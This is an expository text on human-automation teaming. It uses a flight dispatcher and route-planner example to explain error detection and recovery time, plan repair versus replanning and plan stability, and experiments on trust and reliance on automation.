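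Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, found that the pilot who made a slip was usually the one who caught it. Pilots had more trouble detecting their own lapses, in which they forgot to do something, and mistakes, in which they carried out a wrong intention. A likely reason is that someone who slips still has the right intention in mind and can compare the action with it. After a mistake, the action matches the intention, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

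Some slips don't feel wrong to the person making them. Norman's account of human error, which Honig and Oron-Gilad summarise, includes slips in which a familiar routine starts because the circumstances resemble the usual ones. A dispatcher who nearly always enters the fuel at departure might do so out of habit when the planner needs the fuel remaining, and typing it would feel normal.

Fewer of these ways of detecting errors work well when a machine carries out the action. The dispatcher can still notice her own typing slip, but when the planner sends the route, she makes no movement that she could notice. Software can partly fill this gap by comparing the command it sent with what the aircraft did. That comparison would miss the fuel error, though, because the aircraft flies the route the planner calculated. In this respect the machine error resembles a human mistake more than a slip.

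A wrong outcome can still reveal the error if the dispatcher can see it and knows what to expect. If she had worked out the diversion herself, she would have a rough idea of the fuel it needed, and 7.6 tonnes would look like too much for this aircraft. If she only sees "feasible" on the screen, the first visible sign of the error may be a fuel gauge reading an hour later.

Constraints work best, because software can apply them to its own commands as well as to the operator's entries, but they need the right comparison. A form that accepts any figure up to the capacity of the tanks, say 20 tonnes, would reject 68 but accept 8.6. A better form would take the fuel reported an hour ago, 9.2 tonnes, subtract the 2.4 tonnes used since, and question any entry far from 6.8. *Errors and Action Monitoring* reports that changing the environment is usually much more effective against human error than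 rewards and punishments, which supports improving the form rather than reminding operators to type carefully.

Another person can catch the slip only if they see the figure. If the planner sends the captain the turn without the fuel figure it was based on, the captain has nothing to compare with the gauge. Bove (2002) developed a classification of air traffic management errors that covers how an error arose and how people detected and recovered from it. An organisation that records only the causes of errors cannot tell which of its safeguards are catching them.

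### Fitting recovery into the window

Recovery succeeds only if all three stages fit inside the recovery window:

time to detect + time to explain + time to correct < recovery window

Any time that passes before someone notices the error leaves less for the other two stages.

Driving researchers can measure the time available to correct an error fairly directly. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined failures that give the driver no warning and graded them by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The experiment covered a wide range of these times, with and without extra mental load. A driver in this position hardly needs an explanation, since steering back into the lane is the right response to most of the possible causes, but a dispatcher's best response is often less obvious.

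Suppose her aircraft turned south 80 minutes ago with 6.8 tonnes of fuel. It now has 3.6 tonnes, enough for 90 minutes, and its destination is 110 minutes away. The captain reports that the gauge shows 3.6 tonnes while the planner gives 5.4. The nearest airport is 50 minutes behind it. Every further minute on the southern route burns a minute of fuel and adds a minute to the journey back, so the aircraft can reach that airport only if it turns back within 20 minutes.

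The dispatcher could find out exactly what is wrong by comparing the departure records, earlier gauge readings and the fuel flow to each engine, but this would take 25 minutes. Agreeing a new route with the crew and air traffic control would take another five. By then the airport would be 80 minutes away and the aircraft would have fuel for only 60, so her diagnosis would come too late to help. If she instead starts arranging the return at once, the aircraft turns after five minutes and lands with 30 minutes of fuel left.

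The dispatcher can order the return without knowing the cause because returning is acceptable under every explanation she has. If she mistyped the figure, the fuel really is short. If there is a leak, the aircraft has even less time than she thinks. If the gauge is faulty, the airline pays for an unnecessary landing. Some quick responses, however, are safe only if the cause is known. Pumping fuel into the emptier tank would help if the engines had drawn on the tanks unevenly, but it would worsen a leak from that tank. She should therefore keep investigating while the aircraft flies back.

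Investigating first can be worthwhile if it might finish in time, but she needs a firm stopping point. Suppose the shortage is real with probability 0.6, returning at once for an early landing means a loss of 30 units, and continuing too far with too little fuel means a loss of 10,000. If she investigates until she has an answer, her expected loss is 18 when she finishes in time and 6,000 when she does not. She would need to finish in time on more than 99.8% of occasions to do better than returning at once. If she instead orders the return when she has no answer after ten minutes, the loss from an unfinished investigation is also 30. The investigation can then save an unnecessary landing, and its main drawback is a thinner fuel margin. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) used a simulator to study how pilots diagnose and recover from problems with automation, including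 the effect of time pressure.

Programmers have a similar choice when a coding agent breaks a working system. They can often restore the last good version within minutes and look for the bug afterwards, though this will not recall any wrong invoices the broken version has already sent.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Every realistic check misses some errors, so an obvious remedy is to add a second check. Suppose the dispatcher misses 30% of wrong routes, and so does a colleague who checks after her. If their misses are independent, 9% of wrong routes (0.3 × 0.3) get past both of them.

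Now suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to both people, and that each still misses 30% overall. Out of 1,000 errors, 200 are invisible. Each person also misses 100 of the 800 visible errors, or 12.5%. If those misses are independent, both people miss 12.5% of 12.5% of the 800, which is 12.5 errors. Together they miss 212.5 of the 1,000 errors, or about 21%.

Testing each person separately would not reveal the problem, because each still catches 70% of errors. The problem appears when the colleague checks only the errors that the dispatcher missed. The colleague would catch 70% of these if the checks were independent, but with the shared blind spot catches 87.5 out of 300, or 29%. In the accept-or-check rule, this reduces the second check's s by more than half and leaves its cost unchanged.

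A third checker with the same blind spot would reduce the share of missed errors only from 21% to just over 20%, because 20% of errors are invisible to all of these checkers. Halving that invisible share, with the same attention to everything else, would reduce the total to about 11%. An organisation in this position would therefore gain much more from a different source of information than from checking the old one more carefully.

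A person who checks a machine using only the machine's own display is likely to rely on the same data as the machine. After the dispatcher's typing error, she, her colleague and a second planner using the same database would all start from 8.6 tonnes of fuel, so their agreement is no evidence that the figure is right. The cockpit gauge is an independent check because her typing does not affect it.

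More information about a machine's reasoning may not help people recognise its errors. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommendation 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they recognised some of its errors. Participants with a display meant to make the aid transparent followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were inconclusive about whether such a display helps or harms.

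A display is more useful when the person can compare it with something outside the machine. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, a robot conveyed which objects it had detected so that a person could spot any that were missing. An overexposed camera image might cause the robot to miss a white glue bottle that the person can see directly. Similarly, if the planner shows the fuel figure it used, the dispatcher can check it by asking the captain to read the gauge.

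### Sharing the recovery

The dispatcher and the planner can catch different errors. The planner can compare every fuel entry with expected consumption, equally well at any hour. It may have no way to detect that a passenger has collapsed and that the flight now needs to land near a hospital. The dispatcher learns this from a radio call, but she would be poor at checking 200 routes a night for swapped digits.

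Robotics research has studied how people deal with robots' errors much more than how robots deal with people's errors. Of the 52 studies Honig and Oron-Gilad found on failures from the user's point of view, none focused on human errors. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* that robots often fail to detect the errors of the people they work with. Checking typed figures is much simpler than understanding a person's behaviour, and it is valuable because people miss some of their own typing errors.

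Catching an error achieves little if the other party continues to act on it. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people and machines working together must each support the shared effort, be predictable to the other and accept redirection. They must also maintain *common ground*, the shared knowledge that lets each interpret what the other does. The fuel slip shows why these requirements matter, but the paper's argument is conceptual and does not measure how much each one improves recovery.

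To help the dispatcher catch its errors, the planner should show where its important figures came from and how old they are. She is more likely to check the fuel gauge if she sees "Fuel 8.6 tonnes, typed at 21:14" than if she sees only "route feasible". The planner should also show how long she has to reverse the decision. When she rejects a route, she has to give a reason. If the fuel figure is wrong and she enters only "no", the figure stays in the database and the planner will use it to calculate the next route. If the captain has already started to turn back, the dispatcher must enter that too, or the planner may send the crew a new route south.

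Predictable machine behaviour prevents needless corrections. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which people sometimes mistook deliberate but unexpected robot behaviour for an error. If the planner sends a flight north around a storm that the dispatcher has not yet seen, she may override this good decision unless the planner also shows her the storm.

These exchanges take up some of the time available to correct the error. Klein, Woods and colleagues include managing attention and limiting the effort of coordination among their ten challenges, and a planner that listed every input for every flight would do badly on both. For the aircraft flying south, the dispatcher needs to know only the two conflicting fuel figures, where the nearest airport is and that 20 minutes remain to turn back.

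## Why changing a plan during execution differs from planning beforehand

After the dispatcher catches a wrong route, she still needs a new plan for an aircraft that is already flying. *On-line plan repair* changes the broken part of a plan during execution and keeps the rest. *Replanning* makes a new plan from the current state without trying to keep the old one, although some researchers also use the word for plan repair. *Off-line planning* makes the whole plan before anyone carries out any of it.

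A smaller flight makes the differences easier to see. The dispatcher's airline also has a freight aircraft that serves three islands, Ash, Birch and Cedar. This is the plan she approved the evening before:

- 09:00: land on Ash and deliver vaccines
- 10:00: land on Birch and deliver a generator part to a mechanic
- 11:00: land on Cedar and collect blood samples from a nurse
- 12:00: land at base and give the samples to a courier, who leaves at 12:30

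Each stop takes 15 minutes. At 09:10, after the crew has delivered the vaccines, fog closes the airfield on Birch until about 10:45.

### What changes once the plan is running

The crew has already carried out some of the plan. If the dispatcher had known about the fog the evening before, she could have scheduled the islands in any order or sent the part for the generator by boat. Now the aircraft is on Ash with the part on board, and the boat has gone. There is also less left to plan, since three islands can be visited in six orders but two islands in only two orders.

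A new plan also has to take into account why the old one failed. Suppose an engine would not start. If the planner receives only the aircraft's position and goals, neither of which has changed, it will produce the same plan again.

Time spent replanning delays the aircraft. The dispatcher could swap Birch and Cedar. The flight from Ash to Cedar takes an hour, and the flights on to Birch and then to base take 45 minutes each, so an aircraft that leaves Ash at 09:15 lands at base at 12:15, in time for the courier. If the planner instead spends ten minutes finding a route that is eight minutes shorter, the aircraft lands at 12:17. If it searches for 20 minutes and finds nothing better, the swap gets the samples to base at 12:35 and they miss the courier. *Replanning for Situated Robots* (Cashmore, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes the typical view of replanning, in which a robot receives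 the current state, the goal and perhaps some data from the earlier planning. But that state will be out of date by the time a slow planner finishes, and the aircraft can't follow a plan that begins "leave Ash at 09:15" if the plan is ready at 09:25.

The airline has also already paid for a landing on Birch, and the crew has put the Birch crate next to the door, so on Cedar they will have to lift it out of the way to load the samples. The evening before, they could have loaded the aircraft in either order with no extra work.

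Finally, other people have arranged their work around the plan. The mechanic has travelled to Birch, and the nurse expects to finish taking blood at 10:50. The dispatcher has checked the fuel and weather for each flight, and the captain has briefed the crew. If the aircraft goes to Cedar first, the nurse must be ready by 10:15 and the dispatcher has three new flights to check. People began relying on the plan when the airline sent it out, well before take-off, but there is much less time to warn them now.

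Off-line planners can prepare for changes by leaving some decisions open. Bedrax-Weiss, Frank and colleagues, in *Identifying executable plans*, note that plans with every detail fixed often become inconsistent when the environment changes. They favour making some decisions during execution, when the information is most recent. The dispatcher could have left the order of Birch and Cedar open until the aircraft reached Ash. That would have made the fog easier to deal with, but the nurse and the mechanic would have had to be ready all morning.

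### Why reusing a plan can be as hard as making one

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) found no provable gain in efficiency from reusing a plan, although changing a few steps would seem to take a computer less work than planning everything again. Their result comes from a worst-case analysis, which measures how much work a method may need on the hardest problems of a given size.

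Reusing an old plan cannot be easier in general than making a new one, although it may be much easier when the old plan is a good one. In simplified terms, a new planning problem is a reuse problem in which the old plan is empty, so a method that could reuse plans quickly in every case could also make new plans quickly in every case.

Nebel and Koehler also showed that reuse can be strictly harder than planning afresh if the method has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. The method must then find a plan that works and also establish that no other working plan keeps more. A plan with 30 actions left has more than a billion subsets of actions that a new plan might keep. Good software can often rule out most of these subsets without trying them, but it is not guaranteed to do so in the worst case.

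The result does not show that repair is usually slow. A closed airfield leaves most of an airline's plan intact, and Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, found in computer experiments that their repair method was more efficient than replanning. Methods that reuse old plans can also avoid the hardest version of the problem by not requiring the smallest change. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* notes that minimum change is usually not a requirement, but considers it a reasonable one in some settings, such as when someone has already scheduled the old actions and dropping them costs extra. The dispatcher is in this position, so she may have good reason to keep most of her plan even if starting again would be easier for the computer.

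### Plan stability and how to measure it

Fox and colleagues argued that stability is valuable in itself. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they took the word from control theory and used it to mean how similar a new plan is to the old one. They measured the distance between the two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. A smaller distance means a more stable change.

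If the dispatcher swaps Birch and Cedar, the new plan drops three flights (Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar and Cedar to base) and adds three (Ash to Cedar, Cedar to Birch and Birch to base). Both plans include delivering the part and collecting the samples, so only the flights count towards the distance, which is 6.

*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, summarises the case for stability, meaning that a new plan should resemble the old one. The case rests partly on the speed of planning and the quality of the plans, and partly on the mental load on people who watch the plan and the strain on whatever carries it out. The paper's example is a rover on another planet. Mission controllers on Earth have to approve each change to its plan, and the rover has to run mechanical and electrical checks on board. A plan that resembles the old one gives the controllers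 and the rover less to check.

Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, list three reasons someone may need to compare a new plan with the old one. That person may have to tell others who relied on the old plan what changed, or explain the changes to a supervisor. The planner's model of the world may also be incomplete, so a new plan may need more simulation or calculation before anyone uses it. For example, the direct flight from Ash to Cedar might cross a military training area that is missing from the planner's data. The dispatcher checked the original flights the evening before but has never checked this one.

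A new plan that is a small distance from the original can still be hard to check. Suppose the runway on Birch closes for repairs at 11:00 and, after the swap, the aircraft would arrive at 11:15. A dispatcher who checks only the changed actions could miss the problem, because "Deliver the part on Birch" appears in both plans.

The measure also ignores the order of actions. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that the distance between doing *a* then *b* and doing *b* then *a* is zero, even if the results are quite different. The distance between the dispatcher's two plans is 6 only because the flights have their own names. If her planner listed just the jobs on each island and worked out the flights separately, the same swap would have a distance of zero, even though the nurse would still have to be ready 45 minutes early.

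### Keeping commitments instead of actions

A year before Fox and colleagues published their paper, Cushing and Kambhampati argued for a different standard. They held that a good new plan respects the commitments the old one created, and that keeping the two plans similar is only a rough way to do this.

Talamadupula and colleagues developed the idea with the example of a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stop in Las Vegas, where a friend who lives there has arranged to meet the traveller at the airport. Then a cheaper fare becomes available. The friend needs the traveller to be in Las Vegas at the right time, but not to take a particular flight. A planner that records the commitment as "meet the friend" can therefore change both flights and still keep it. Talamadupula and colleagues also count a non-refundable fare the traveller may have paid, and a deadline in Los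 Angeles, as commitments.

A planner can treat commitments as *soft constraints*, meaning that a new plan may break one but is penalized for doing so. If every commitment were compulsory, a serious disruption might leave no valid plan. Penalties also let some commitments count more than others.

The freight flight shows how similarity and commitments can conflict. The dispatcher could hold the aircraft on Ash until 10:00 and then carry on as planned. It would reach Birch at 10:45, as the fog clears, and land at base at 12:45, a quarter of an hour too late for the courier. This plan keeps every action and adds only "wait", so its distance from the old plan is 1. Swapping Birch and Cedar has a distance of 6, but the samples reach the courier in time and the mechanic still gets the part. If the samples will spoil without the courier, the less similar plan is clearly better.

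In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulated warehouse where packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. They set the same planning software to aim for speed, similarity to the old plan, or keeping commitments. The software was by far the fastest when it ignored the old plan. When it aimed for similarity, its plans generally broke the most commitments, including more than plans made from scratch.

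Even the new plan most similar to the original has to change something, and other people may have been relying on the actions it changes. Some of the actions it keeps may no longer do what they were meant to do because the world has changed. In the dispatcher's case, "fly from Cedar to base" stays in the plan but no longer gets the samples to the courier. The warehouse simulation shows that a planner's designer cannot pick one of these aims and expect to achieve the others as well. It counted all broken commitments equally, so it does not measure how much harm each kind of plan would do.

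### Guaranteeing the smallest change

According to Saetti and Scala's *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022), no earlier planning system guaranteed that a repaired plan would be as close as possible to the original. Their method provides this guarantee by *compilation*, rewriting the repair problem as an ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve.

In the rewritten problem, using an action from the old plan adds no penalty. Each action that the old plan did not contain adds a penalty of 1, and so does each old action that the new plan leaves out. If the old plan uses an action twice, a third use also adds 1. A plan's total penalty then equals its distance from the old plan, so software that finds the plan with the lowest penalty also finds the most stable one.

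The guarantee holds only if the software finds the optimal plan. Many planners stop at the first acceptable plan, or improve it until they run out of time, and a dispatcher with five minutes might have to use one of these. The rewritten problem also ranks plans by how many actions they change instead of by the usual measures, such as fuel, so a plan that burns twice as much fuel as another ranks higher if it changes one fewer action.

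For the freight flight, waiting on Ash has a penalty of 1 and swapping the islands has a penalty of 6, so the method would select waiting. The dispatcher can prevent this by making the courier's deadline a condition that every plan must meet. She therefore has to identify the important commitments before the guarantee is much use.

### When to repair, replan or abandon

A plan does not always need to change when something goes wrong. Doyle and Wellman, in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, argued that parts of a large plan should be revised only if finding and revising them is expected to be better than using the original plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula, intended for AI agents, for choosing between ways of revising a plan.

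The paper is a single-author preprint, dated November 2026, from an investment firm that focuses on AI. Tewari discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. The only tests are the paper's own numerical checks, including 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model with no violations of its claims. These checks support the algebra but do not show that the costs of changing real plans match the model's assumptions. Tewari compares the model with published experiments only in general terms and ran no new experiments with deployed agents.

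The three choices have these values:

- Repair: V − Q − r − σm
- Replan: V − k − σM
- Abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan available after the disruption, before any deductions. Q is how much worse the repaired plan is than that plan. The work of repairing subtracts r, and the work of replanning subtracts k. Repair changes m actions, replanning changes M, and σ is the burden each change puts on other people. W is the value of the best alternative to carrying on, such as handing the problem to a person.

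Tewari assumes that Q, r and m all grow as more of the plan is damaged, while the burden of replanning and the number of actions it changes stay the same. Under these assumptions, repair is best when the damage is slight, and as the damage increases, the best choice switches from repair to replanning or abandoning the plan at most once. If each change burdens other people enough, replanning may never become better than repair, even when the whole plan is damaged.

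### How damage spreads through a plan

When an action fails during execution, the damage depends on how many later actions relied on it. For example, a small aircraft might make ten short flights in a day, each starting where the last one ended. If the first flight fails, all ten need to be reviewed, but a failure on the last flight affects only that one. If a failure is equally likely on any of the ten, it affects (10 + 9 + … + 1)/10 = 5.5 flights on average.

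Tewari gives a general formula for this average. For a plan of n actions, it is

1 + (number of dependent pairs)/n

where a dependent pair is two actions of which the later one relies on the earlier one, directly or through others. A serial plan of ten actions has 45 such pairs, which again gives 5.5. If two aircraft make five flights each, there are ten pairs for each aircraft, and the average is 1 + 20/10 = 3. If ten aircraft make one flight each, no flight depends on another and the average is 1.

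An airline that divides its flights between two aircraft makes its plan easier to repair, because a failure affects fewer flights on average, though it may have to pay for a second crew. The average also falls as the day goes on, because a failure can affect only the remaining flights. Once a single aircraft has flown five of its ten flights, a failure on one of the other five affects three on average.

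These figures are upper estimates of the actual damage. If the third flight fails but another aircraft can get the passengers and crew to the same place on time, the later flights may need no changes. Failures are also not equally likely at every point in the plan. Morning fog, for example, mostly affects early flights, which have the most flights depending on them in a serial plan.

### The price of each change

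Suppose repairing a plan gives a result 8 units worse than replanning. Repair also carries a penalty of 2 units and changes 2 actions, while replanning carries a penalty of 1 unit and changes 7 actions. Before counting the burden on other people, repair is worse by 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 units. But it changes five fewer actions, so it is better overall if the burden on other people is more than 9/5 = 1.8 units per change.

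The table adds two assumptions to this example: the best new plan is worth 40 before costs, and abandoning the plan is worth 20.

| Cost to others of each change | Repair | Replan | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 39 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 32 | 20 |
| 1.8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| 6 | 18 | −3 | 20 |

When each change imposes a burden of 3 units on others, repair is the best choice even though the repaired plan is much worse in itself. When the burden exceeds 5 units, abandoning the plan is better than either way of changing it.

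The right penalty for changing a plan is hard to set. Tewari leaves the choice to a system's designers or users and applies the same penalty to every change. On the freight flight, waiting on Ash changes only one action, so the penalty would be very small, even though the wait makes the samples miss the courier. Swapping the islands changes six actions, so the penalty would be six times as large. It would make more sense to penalize each broken commitment, as Talamadupula and colleagues do, and to add a smaller penalty for the work of checking each change.

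Some penalties for changing a plan are the same however many actions change. The captain, for example, has to read and accept any new plan, whether it changes two actions or seven. Because this penalty is the same for repair and replanning, it does not affect the choice between them, but it does give the dispatcher a reason to keep a slightly inferior plan. If the penalty for getting approval is 5 units and a revised plan would be only 3 units better, she should keep the current one.

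Repairs can also add up over a long day, leaving a burden that Tewari calls *patch debt*. A route patched three times may still contain a detour around a storm that has since passed, and the next repair has to work around that detour. In the model, an agent repairs the plan until this burden outweighs the savings, and then replans. This conclusion depends on every repair adding to the burden, and Tewari acknowledges that a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce it.

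The dispatcher may also not know how bad the damage is. Suppose it is equally likely to be slight or severe. Repair is worth 6 units more than replanning if the damage is slight and 10 units less if it is severe. Without knowing which, she should replan, because repair would be 2 units worse on average. If she finds out first, she can repair in the half of cases where the damage is slight and gain 6 units. Finding out is therefore worth 3 units on average, and she should do it only if doing so loses her less than that. If replanning were better in both cases, finding out would not change her decision and would be worth nothing.

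### If replanning were free

Tewari expects AI systems based on language models to replan with less and less effort. He argues that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. In the example above, cutting the effort of replanning from 1 to zero raises the break-even penalty for a change from 1.8 to 2. If changes don't burden other people, replanning is worth 40 and repair 30. The same reasoning applies when the plan is only slightly damaged, as long as repair takes some effort or makes the plan a little worse.

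Tewari's claim holds even when money has already been spent. The airline has paid for the landing on Birch, so a planner that takes the payment into account will treat that landing as free when it makes a new plan. It will include Birch only if going there is now the best choice. The same is true of the crate by the door, provided that the planner takes into account how long the crate takes to move. Such facts can make a new plan resemble the old one, but they do not justify keeping a worse plan.

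A more serious problem is that a new plan may fail. The claim comes from the basic version of the model, in which new plans always succeed, and it no longer holds in general in an appendix that allows them to fail. Suppose a new plan has a 90% chance of working and is worth 100 if it works and 40 if it fails. It is worth 94 on average, before subtracting anything for making the plan. A repair that is certain to work is worth 96 after subtracting 3 for lost quality and 1 for making the repair, so it is better even though nobody else relies on the old plan.

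This situation may be common when the planner's model of the world is incomplete. The dispatcher has checked the original flights and the crew has flown one of them, but a new plan may depend on something nobody has tested. A much-patched plan could be riskier than a new one, in which case the same calculation favours replanning. The claim is therefore right only if "free" replanning also means that a new plan is as likely to work as a repaired one.

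It is also broader than it sounds, because Tewari counts the work of human oversight among the burdens on others. Suppose software replans a flight every six minutes, when a new radar picture arrives, and each plan saves a little fuel. If the dispatcher takes three minutes to check a plan, she spends half of every hour on this one flight, and she has a dozen others. Each new plan may improve the flight, but she would do better with a planner that changes the route only when the saving is worth three minutes of her time.

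## Laboratory experiments on trust and reliance

A dispatcher learns how far to trust her route planner mostly by watching it work. She seldom sees it fail on the job, and when it does, other things are often going wrong too. In a laboratory, researchers can choose when a machine fails, give a remedy to only some participants, and measure what each group does next.

### Faults in a simulated milk plant

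Several influential experiments used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. Jieun Lee used a version of it to repeat the early work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discards hotter milk as burned, and sends cooler milk round again. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible and can set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

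In the original experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and recorded how much they used it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent equipment in the same plant. Operators used automation they trusted, but when they distrusted it they watched it more closely and took manual control.

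*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a similar plant. In the first, John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, found that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials instead of all at once. In Jieun Lee's experiments, trust lost to a fault came back after people had used the machine without further errors.

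Part of the early work has not been replicated. Muir and Moray had found that trust in an unfamiliar machine depended first on faith (an expectation that it will cope with future situations), then on its dependability, and last on how predictable its actions were. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found that faith was not the best predictor. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The failure concerns the order in which the sources of trust develop and does not overturn the link between faults and trust, although Jieun Lee found that faults had a fairly small effect in the milk plant.

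### Trust compared with self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, people's choice between manual and automatic control followed their trust in the machine combined with their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. An operator who doubts an automatic pump may still leave it on if she doubts her own skill more. A model that included changes in trust and confidence over time, along with each person's standing preference, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. The standing preferences explained some of that variation, and they matched people's general attitudes to automation in a third experiment.

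These results look hard to reconcile with a review of 14 articles in Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. In that review, the correlation between people's trust ratings and their use of a machine averaged only 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. In an early experiment by Lee and Moray with 18 people, all three correlations were slightly negative.

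Both findings can be right. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the pump at 8 out of 10 and her own skill at 9, while another rates his trust at 5 and his skill at 3. The first controls the pump by hand and the second leaves it on automatic, so the person with more trust uses the machine less. Both use automatic control only when they trust it more than their own skill, so either would switch if their trust changed enough. Comparisons between people, which Patton averaged, can miss a pattern that is clear when researchers follow each person over time.

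Small samples also make the results hard to interpret. Patton lists two correlations between trust and use of automation for Muir and Moray's operators, 0.71 and −0.16, each from six people. With six people, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.97.

In Patton's three experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence by a wider margin. The first experiment used a warehouse-management task, and the other two asked people to detect hostile ships. Making the warehouse task harder did not affect how much people used the automation. In the second experiment, use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels, and in the third, use depended on how heavy people felt their workload was. The third result fits the accept-or-check rule, in which a busy operator accepts more because each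 check takes time she needs for other work.

*The dynamics of trust* compared human and automated partners in simulated process control. Trust was related to task allocation in the same way for both, but the relationship was weaker for human partners.

### How much one error should matter

A fall in trust after an error is not a mistake in itself, because the error is evidence about the machine. A simple standard comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which suits a machine of fixed but unknown reliability. It estimates the chance of success as

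(successes + 1)/(trials + 2)

After 20 good routes and no bad ones, the rule gives the planner an estimated reliability of 21/22, or 95.5%. One bad route lowers the estimate to 21/23, or 91.3%. If the bad route had come after 200 good ones, the estimate would have fallen only from 99.5% to 99.0%. An early error should therefore reduce even a reasonable operator's trust more than a late one would.

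Trust should also return more slowly than it falls. After the bad route, the planner would need 21 more good routes to bring the estimate back to 95.5%. So the gradual recovery in the milk plant does not by itself show that operators overreact to errors. A researcher would also have to show that the error led them to choose a worse option.

In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants tie their payment to the forecasts of either an algorithm or a person, who was sometimes the participant. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

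The same researchers later tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result, even when they could make only very small adjustments. For a dispatcher, the equivalent might be a planner that let her move the turning point by a few miles. But while a slight adjustment barely changes a forecast, a small change to a route can take an aircraft into a storm, so the planner would have to check the altered route again.

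*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of six studies, describes a conflicting experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which reliance fell less than trust ratings after an AI system made errors, and over-reliance continued. The results may differ partly because people faced different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster, while someone who receives advice case by case can complain about the adviser and still accept its next suggestion. Whatever the reason, a drop in trust ratings is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change.

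### Blaming the wrong machine

An operator who supervises several machines also has to remember which ones made mistakes. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in each drone's photographs as friendly or hostile, and the students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. The labels were always correct for some students, while for others one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time.

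Students who received no information about accuracy rated all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often, even when one was much worse than the rest. The drones' average accuracy was 92.5%. A student who treated them as a single system and expected that figure from each would overestimate the bad one by 22.5 percentage points and underestimate the other three by 7.5.

Other students learned the accuracy of each drone beforehand and saw after every response whether it had been right. Their trust differed much more between the bad drone and the good ones, but Shaw concluded that this did not improve their performance. This suggests that calibrated trust alone may not be enough. Shaw's result also differs from Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one component did not spread to others, probably because the drones all did the same job while the parts of the milk plant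 did different ones. An airline with four copies of the same planner should therefore expect something closer to Shaw's result.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

A remedy can make people accept more good advice, less bad advice, or more or less of both. Trust ratings don't show which of these has happened, and overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose a friendlier display makes the dispatcher accept an extra ten percentage points of the planner's routes, whether they are right or wrong. If the planner is right 80 times in 100, she accepts eight more right routes and two more wrong ones per 100, so six more of her decisions are correct. But missing a right route loses $10,000 and accepting a wrong one loses $100,000, so the display saves her $80,000 and loses her $200,000. It would be worthwhile only if the planner were right more than 91% of the time.

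Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that people who saw an automated aid make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the extra trust.

Two recent experiments are detailed enough to separate right acceptances from wrong ones. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) varied how well a machine judged its own work. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) varied how quickly advice arrived.

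| Experiment and condition | Followed the machine when it was right | Followed the machine when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warmsley and colleagues, raw confidence | 77% | 48% |
| Warmsley and colleagues, learned self-assessment | 90% | 24% |
| Baker and colleagues, fast and less accurate AI | 87% | up to 50% |
| Baker and colleagues, slow and more accurate AI | 90% | up to 39% |

The percentages in the first two rows come from average counts in the first round of the experiment and assume that the machine was right on exactly 40 of 50 images. In the last two rows, the figures for wrong advice are upper limits because some errors may have been late responses.

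### A machine that knows when to ask

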